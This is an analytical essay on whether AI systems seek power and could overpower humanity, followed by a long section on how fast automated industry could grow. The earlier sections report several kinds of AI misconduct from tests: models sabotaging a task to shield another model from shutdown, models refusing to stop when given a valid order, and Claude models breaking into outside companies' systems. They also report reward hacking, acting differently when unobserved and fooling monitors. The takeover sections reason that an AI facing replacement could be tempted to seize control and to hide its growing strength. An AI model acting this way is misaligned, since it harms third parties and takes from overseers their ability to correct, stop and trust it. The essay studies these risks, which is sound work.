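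The models damaged their assigned task to protect another model, so pursuit of that task can't explain their behavior. Omohundro's argument doesn't predict it either, since the other model's survival did nothing for the assigned goal. The behavior looks more like human loyalty. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The researchers list role-play, patterns from training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for preservation as possible explanations, but they don't know which is right.

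### Four break-ins during tests

Laboratory scenarios leave open whether a model would behave the same way if the consequences were real, but four accidents at Anthropic provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live.

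The models behaved quite differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security firms that check new software, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account.
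- An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. A fault in the test prevented it from stopping, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that Mythos 5, at least, had reasoned its way to a convenient belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

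Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

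The model also tended to carry on with what it was already doing. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three further steps since then.

Anthropic attributes all this to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other models. The prompt also contributed by telling the models that nothing was real. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that these models had hidden goals, but considerable evidence that a system can do serious harm while single-mindedly pursuing an assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

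Newer models misbehaved less often in simulations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates probably overstate how often models would act this way in ordinary use. Anthropic also simulated coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

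Anthropic has some evidence that training explains the difference. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a separate experiment, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to encourage reward hacking. That version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested did so. Cheating on tests can apparently generalise to more serious misconduct, and commercial pressure can lead a careful company to release the less cautious model.

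### Do AI systems gather resources?

The argument about displacement depends heavily on a drive for resources, and there is little evidence on whether AI systems have one. The most direct test is *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which put seven leading models in charge of a realistic computer system and gave them a total of 2,800 ordinary maintenance jobs. It looked for *power-seeking*, defined as gaining resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the job required. For example, a model might give itself permanent access to a machine after finishing a repair.

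An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs. Estimates for individual models ranged from zero to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often seemed confused about its instructions and began later jobs on its list without permission. A threat to shut models down for poor work did not raise the overall rate.

Resource acquisition averaged a score of 0.87% before human correction, and one small model, GPT-5 mini, accounted for more than half of that. The category included collecting unnecessary data and exploring the network as well as hoarding computing power, so the figure may overstate how often models tried to gain anything valuable.

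To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told one model to acquire extra privileges and persist despite orders to stop, and the judge flagged every run. The test therefore probably didn't miss blatant cases, though subtle ones would be harder to detect. A more important limit is that the jobs were short. Each allowed at most 25 exchanges with the computer, and a system with a short repair to finish has little use for money or extra machines. The result is good evidence that these models don't habitually grab resources, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would behave with months to work and a goal such as increasing a company's profits.

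Some models refused to abandon a job when a message with the correct security code ordered them to. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60–70%. Their stated reason was generally that the order might be forged. Developers train models to distrust suspicious messages, so the refusals probably reflect misplaced caution more than a goal of continuing to run. In either case, an engineer in an emergency would face a model that refuses to stop.

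Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model seeking resources outside a laboratory. To publish its software, it needed an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for payment details and cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found and used a free email service. This behavior fits Omohundro's argument, because the model sought money as a means to an unrelated goal. But it sought only enough for the task, and Anthropic reports no evidence that it sought money for any other purpose. No test described here has shown a model steadily accumulating resources for a lasting goal of its own.

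### Understanding a value and having it

Some philosophers think language models have made older fears about literal-minded machines obsolete. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then proposed Russell's plan. It refused immediately, on the grounds that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

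Thorstad draws on an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. On this argument, developers no longer have to reduce everything people care about to a formula, because the model can work out what a request leaves unsaid. Thorstad adds that broad training should make goal misgeneralisation rarer. An agent that knows only keys and chests may confuse the two, but any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He grants that some errors will remain, but argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for catastrophe.

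This is a strong reply to the cancer example, and everyday experience supports it, since people often give language models vague instructions and usually get roughly what they meant. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. o3 went ahead with a plan that it knew went against the user's wishes. Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the real company, it said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none, so it had the relevant moral knowledge but did not use it until asked.

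GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence for the same reason. GPT-4o was answering a question about a hypothetical plan, and training rewards good answers to such questions. An agent that has spent hours on a difficult task is in a different position, especially if training has mostly rewarded it for finishing. METR suggests that its tests resemble training that rewards finishing tasks more than training that teaches models to follow people's wishes, which may be why o3 could disapprove of cheating and still do it.

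Moral understanding still makes models easier to correct. Clear instructions ended most resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test, and extra training on when to give up reduced biased reasoning in Claude. The tomato agent, by contrast, could not have benefited from an explanation of what its designers wanted. Thorstad is also right that the known failures are far from an attempt to take over the world. His argument is weaker where it relies on greater capability to solve the problem, because more capable models get better at finding shortcuts as well as at understanding why people object to them.

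People can correct only the problems they notice. METR warns that punishing detected cheating may teach models to cheat in ways people don't detect, since a model that is never caught scores at least as well as an honest one. AI monitors can also be misled. One that Anthropic tested flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the break-in when the monitor could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about half when Anthropic removed those claims.

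Models also change their behaviour when they believe they are being watched. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, some graded a colleague accurately when they believed someone was monitoring them and inflated the marks when they believed nobody was. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it the answers were private, and in 13% otherwise. This makes good test results harder to trust, and Anthropic warns that the problem may grow as more capable models recognise tests and behave better in them. Suspecting that a situation is fake can also be associated with worse behaviour. In every simulated run of the Mythos 5 incident that involved severe harm, the model took at least part of the situation to be fake. Mythos 5 had written the same while it was attacking real systems.

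## Whether a superintelligence could prevail over humanity

Current models have cheated, broken into computers and occasionally refused orders, but people have stayed in charge. The fourth step of the argument is about whether people could stop systems that are far more capable or numerous, assuming those systems want power over humanity, whatever the reason.

### The comparison with gorillas

In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that humans owe their power over other animals to intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than people could be very powerful relative to people. He gave the example of gorillas, which are much stronger than humans but whose fate now depends on what humans decide.

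*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, objects that the comparison leaves out the important part, which is what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. This is a fair objection, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Gorillas never designed humans, tested them or had a way to switch them off. People with brains much like ours also lived for perhaps 200,000 years before they dominated the planet, and they needed farming, writing, states and industry to do it.

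In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences, because they can do things no individual can. If he is right, humans displaced gorillas by acting as societies rather than through individual cleverness. A machine would therefore have to outdo whole societies to displace humanity, which is much harder than outscoring any one person on a test.

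Still, machines might build something like a society far faster than humans did. A machine that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do a century of thinking in a year. Training a surgeon takes decades, but a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has a computer to run it on. An update can pass on what one copy learns to the others, and copies that share a goal have less reason to distrust one another than people do. A system better at science than any human could also invent technology its opponents lacked.

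Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" includes hacking, persuasion, making money and strategy. A good strategist would avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. A long period without such attempts would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a very capable system than for a less capable one.

### How one system could get far ahead

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose two AI projects progress in the same way, but one is six months behind. If the quality of their systems, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as good. If AI begins to improve itself and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as good.

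Rivals may not stay six months behind, since they can steal a model or copy the ideas behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, point out that the core techniques are well known and that other states can match the leading systems within months. This makes a lasting lead unlikely at today's pace, but if progress became much faster, a lead of months might be enough.

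Even a huge lead in one technology might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the world. It had few bombs at first, and a war of conquest would have been horrifying and costly. Horror might not deter a misaligned machine, but the machine would still need enough physical means to win.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

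Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever has just trained one has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

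Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that one copy needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work

A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. It equals about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion.

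The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. If training took a tenth of the assumed computing power and each copy needed ten times the assumed amount to run, there would be about 3 million copies, closer to the size of the US armed forces. Current models also do better on hard problems when they reason longer, which leaves less computing power for other copies. But Karnofsky thinks the initial population could quickly grow to billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

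Karnofsky compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He expects that the obvious defence, switching off the computers, would be difficult because by then businesses would rely on AI everywhere, perhaps even to operate robots and weapons, and some people would side with the machines. He expects warning signs, but the AIs could still go from obeying to fighting very quickly, as people in revolutions can once they see that others will join them.

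Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they work together to do it. The second assumption matters as much as the first, because 300 million copies doing separate tasks for 300 million users would not be acting together any more than the employees of all the world's companies are.

### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that intelligence brings power so directly. He writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and few physicists have had comparable authority.

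This counts against the idea that a single machine could outwit the world, but much less against Karnofsky's argument. Patel notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Intelligence can make a society powerful without making its cleverest members powerful. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business.

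Intelligence also has to work through the physical world, where faster thinking does not make cells grow or concrete set any sooner. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economist Noah Smith observes that most people went on living and working much as before after AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem. Some observers attribute this to bottlenecks such as regulation, while others suspect that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The explanation matters because a hostile machine might get around regulation but could do nothing about diminishing returns.

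Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits in two skills useful in a takeover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that people will have AI tools too, but this answer works only if those tools keep serving the people who use them.

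### Slow institutions and fast attackers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the same two researchers give a more general reason to expect slow change. They expect AI to take decades to transform society because inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products across the economy each have their own speed limits.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after a year of remarkable AI results. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended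 tasks. When leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task, so success in mathematics is limited evidence that a system could do it.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a better design can't remove them. They are right that more thinking won't shorten a five-year trial, but a sufficiently inventive machine could look for a plan that doesn't need the trial.

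Kapoor and Narayanan concede a larger gap in this defence, which is that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They have human attackers in mind, but the same would be true of a misaligned AI, so slow adoption protects people's jobs better than their security. The models that broke into companies during tests in 2026 didn't need the approval and staff training that a hospital needs before it can use a new system.

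For security, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. Slow adoption does help in one respect, because a hostile system could do less if people had put fewer factories, robots and weapons under AI control.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, one hostile system would face opponents of similar ability. The entrepreneur Craig Kaplan made this case in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a debate with Shapira. Kaplan puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks networks of AIs could reduce it below 0.01% because the AIs would check one another's work faster than humans can think.

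Having several AIs watch for a plot helps more when the AIs differ from one another. If ten systems each have a 50% chance of missing a plot and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same plots, the chance is still 50%.

Other AIs might also notice the plot and join it. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs won't help if they all want something different from what humans want and are willing to cooperate with one another. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, some models protected other models from shutdown, which is a little evidence that AIs may be lenient toward each other. Even rivals can make deals at a weaker party's expense. In the 1880s, the European powers distrusted one another but still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa.

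Rivalry among AIs would protect people better if some of the AIs wanted what people want, or had modest goals that the existing order satisfied. Those AIs would have a reason to report a plot. Developers could make this more likely by having differently trained models monitor one another.

### Dependence on people

AI systems also need people to keep them running. Data centres use electricity, cooling water and replacement chips, which depend on mines, power stations, factories and millions of workers, so a machine that wiped out humanity today would soon stop working.

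A superintelligence's dependence on human labour is a good reason not to expect an early war of extermination, but a weaker reason to rule out a takeover. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. A machine could likewise leave workers in their jobs and take control of the decisions, or it could cooperate until robots were able to replace them. How long that would take depends on how fast automated industry can grow. In the meantime, people would have leverage if they recognised the danger and could agree to withhold their work.

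### Why not make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational opponents should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this logic in 1995. Suppose humanity and an AI system dispute resources worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to humanity. Any division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both.

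Deals can still fail if neither side can bind itself to keep them. Companies rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but no court could enforce a judgment against a superintelligence, and a present-day AI system cannot sue a developer who breaks a promise. A company might promise not to change a model's goals and then retrain it the next day. The model would have reason to doubt what it is told, since developers often test models in fictional situations. People would also have reason to doubt the model, because some models behave differently when they think nobody is watching.

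A rapid shift in power makes the problem worse. Suppose the AI has only a 10% chance of winning this year but will have a 90% chance next year. If people fight now, perhaps by forcibly shutting the system down, they can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. If they wait, the AI could expect 80 from a war, so it will accept no less, and people will get at most 20. The AI could promise this year to leave them 80 permanently, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise. People therefore have reason to act early, which gives the AI reason to hide its growing strength.

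A model whose developers are about to replace it may never be more powerful than it is now, which gives it a reason to try to take control even if it would probably fail.

Both problems look more severe between people and AI than between most states. The balance of power between states usually shifts over years or decades, while AI could improve greatly in months. But people and AI have some options that states lack. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, they could check whether it meant to keep a promise. Companies could build a record of keeping their promises to models, and governments could slow AI development so that power shifted less abruptly.

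None of this would help much if the AI could win easily, so bargaining has the best chance while both sides still have a lot to lose. In the example, the range of possible deals is 20 wide because the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20. If the AI were almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would have no need to offer people more than a tiny share.

### Losing influence without a takeover

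People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people hand over their work and decisions to AI bit by bit, until human interests no longer steer the economy, culture or the state.

Their argument starts with why these institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that the institutions need people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer earns a living too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

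If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, the need for people would decline. Companies that insisted on careful human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and states would fear falling behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might have just as little reason to listen to voters. With automated police and soldiers, it would also have less reason to fear a revolt.

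Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves could persist even if it ruined its human followers.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but have less influence. Suppose people direct 99% of the economy and AI systems direct 1%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%, people will be about 80% richer after 20 years but will direct slightly less than half of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI activity drives up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction.

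The obvious remedies can create new problems. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

### How this differs from a takeover

A takeover requires AI systems that act against human wishes and usually involves a plan that people could discover, but gradual disempowerment requires neither. Elections might continue and the economy might boom while people lost control, with no obvious moment to resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many contributing agents and no single defining event.

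Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to have drives. Each system could do exactly what its user asked and never resist being switched off. Competition would take the place of the drives in Omohundro's argument, because companies and states that gathered resources and cut costs would grow at the expense of the rest. As Kulveit and colleagues stress, making each AI system faithful to its developer's intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

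The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies tend to provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so fear of AI could change its course long before machines did most of the work. There are already signs of this in the resistance to self-driving cars and the bans on legal advice from AI that Kapoor and colleagues complain about.

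Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise resistance. Jedlička is probably right that there would be a fight, but people could still lose it. A strike is powerful only when the strikers are hard to replace, so resistance has a much better chance before AI can do most jobs than after.

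Ownership is another weak point. If AI systems obey their owners, the loss of jobs could leave a small group of people in charge, which would be a disaster for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. For humanity to lose control, competition would have to push the owners aside too. That could happen if owners who let AI make every decision and reinvested all their profits outgrew those who didn't. Owners could agree to limit this race, or a government could force them to, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they cooperate.

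Gradual disempowerment would also make a takeover easier. At present, a hostile system would depend on human workers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to help. Each job that people hand over to AI systems removes some of that protection. If those systems turned out to be misaligned, they might already hold most of the power they would otherwise have to seize.

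## How fast automated industry could grow

How long a hostile machine would need human workers depends on how quickly robots and automated factories could multiply.

Labour limits growth today because more factories need more people to run them, and factories can't produce people. Income per person in the richest economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. If robots did all the work, factories could produce the workers too. Output would then be proportional to the stock of machines, buildings and power plants, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, and growth would depend on how fast that stock could produce more of itself.

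Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) why industry is not already growing this fast. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would achieve little, because the extra machines would stand idle.

### Today's starting point

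The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure quoted on the company blog OrbDoc. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, or about a quarter of 1% of the world's energy use. The agency projects 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, about half of 1% of today's energy use.

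Investment is growing faster. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year. For comparison, Binder values the equipment, buildings and public infrastructure behind US production at about $34 trillion. The four companies are mostly buying computing power, which does little by itself to make steel or machine tools. Economic growth in the United States and other rich countries has stayed moderate, and productivity has barely risen.

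### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe how this could change in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they call rough.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It could watch each worker through a phone or other sensors, give advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these would give a one-time increase in output of roughly tenfold.

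That estimate looks generous. The tripling is based on the gap between top and average firms, and better management can't close all of that gap. Binder attributed only about a third of a similar gap between factories to management, research, computing and workers' education. The rest reflected factors such as location, pricing and measurement errors.

In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in about one year. Their preferred estimate starts from US manufacturing, where the value added each year is about half the value of the equipment and buildings. If all of that added value went into new equipment and buildings, the stock of both would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might halve that time.

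Robots would also get easier to make. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. After about six years, the stock would be about 260,000 times its original size and doubling in under a week. Nobody has measured a learning curve for robots over anything close to that range.

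The third stage is *nanotechnology*, in which atomic-scale machines build almost any structure. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robot populations could ever double. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The biological comparison shows that physics allows flies to multiply this fast, but it is poor evidence that anyone could design a fly-sized machine that helps to build power stations.

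### Binder's calculation

Binder's series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates the second stage in much more detail. It assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that technology is otherwise the same as today.

The calculation uses *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machine parts. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict US steel needs in 1950, and his forecast was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The tables Binder uses cover 398 industries, and he combines them with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out.

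The aim is to find the *von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if all their output goes back into production. In symbols:

*x* = A*x* + D*x* + *g*K*x*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. A*x* is what the industries use up in production, D*x* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and K*x* is the equipment and buildings they need. Growing at rate *g* requires new equipment and buildings worth *g*K*x* each year.

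Suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires 50 cents' worth of machinery. That leaves 40 cents for new machinery, so the growth rate *g* is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8 a year. With 398 industries, a computer finds the mix that gives the highest *g*. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5% today.

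Binder's central result is a continuous growth rate of 0.79 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about ten and a half months. This assumes that factories run around the clock, as they might in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance. With today's working hours, the rate is 0.56 a year and the doubling time is about 15 months.

The result isn't specific to American industry. Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, Binder found rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States. Binder excluded Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

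### What slows it down

The table adds one obstacle at a time, with factories running around the clock.

| The calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel extraction | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
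| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working day and night, replaces about four full-time workers. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing, the annual growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise to 18 months. That is a considerable slowdown, although Binder claims in his August article that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

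As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. The extra equipment would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the rest. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall to 0.58.

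*Delays.* A half-built factory produces nothing. If an economy could grow at rate *k* without delays, and new equipment takes *L* years to come into use, its actual rate *g* satisfies:

*g* = *k*e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

A six-month construction delay lowers a growth rate of 0.79 per year to 0.59, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.37. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective delay is about half the building time, because builders don't need all the materials on the first day. Binder's table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

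*Consumption* has the largest effect. People would choose how much to consume, and Binder's figure of 0.32 depends on a standard economic model of how they weigh the present against the future. Competition might push consumption down. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

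### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly today's economy could reach that mix without lowering anyone's standard of living. Machinery and metal production could double in months. Energy production would grow more slowly, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the energy industry is already large. Even if all output above current consumption went into growth, energy output couldn't double in the first two years after full automation.

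With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. A hostile machine that took power at the start would therefore need people for some years, unless it had much better technology than today's. This is the main reassurance in Binder's results, but it is limited because the robots would take over more of the work each year.

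Better methods could shorten the process. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses only technology that exists or once existed, but lets industries change how they use it. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. A rapidly growing economy also has little need for a machine that lasts 30 years when a cheaper one could help build several replacements within two years. Some old methods would make sense again. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage if workers are cheap.

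Together these changes raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, which means industry doubles every four to eight months. Binder is most confident about the offices and much less sure how flimsily equipment can be built before it wears out too fast. The estimate also leaves out all the time that companies now spend waiting for permits.

### Energy payback time

Every machine takes energy to build, including the machines that supply energy. The *energy payback time* of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits growth.

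Today's solar technology does badly by this measure. Binder puts the payback time of a power industry built from large solar farms at 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The comparable time for oil and gas extraction is about six weeks. In a version of the model without offices, switching from fossil fuels to solar power lowers the growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, which raises the doubling time from about seven months to about 17.

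Today's panels take so much energy to make mostly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the economy is doubling every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help power the production of more panels. Binder therefore designed one to last a year. It is a plastic film that weighs about as much per square meter as thick paper, and robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two thin layers of *perovskite*, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, generate the electricity.

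At a sunny site, each square metre of film would deliver an average of 40 watts, counting nights and dust. Making it takes about 4.1 million joules:

4,100,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day

Adding cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line to the panel raises the energy payback time to about ten days. If industry could make every material with the least energy that chemistry allows, the payback time would fall to about three days.

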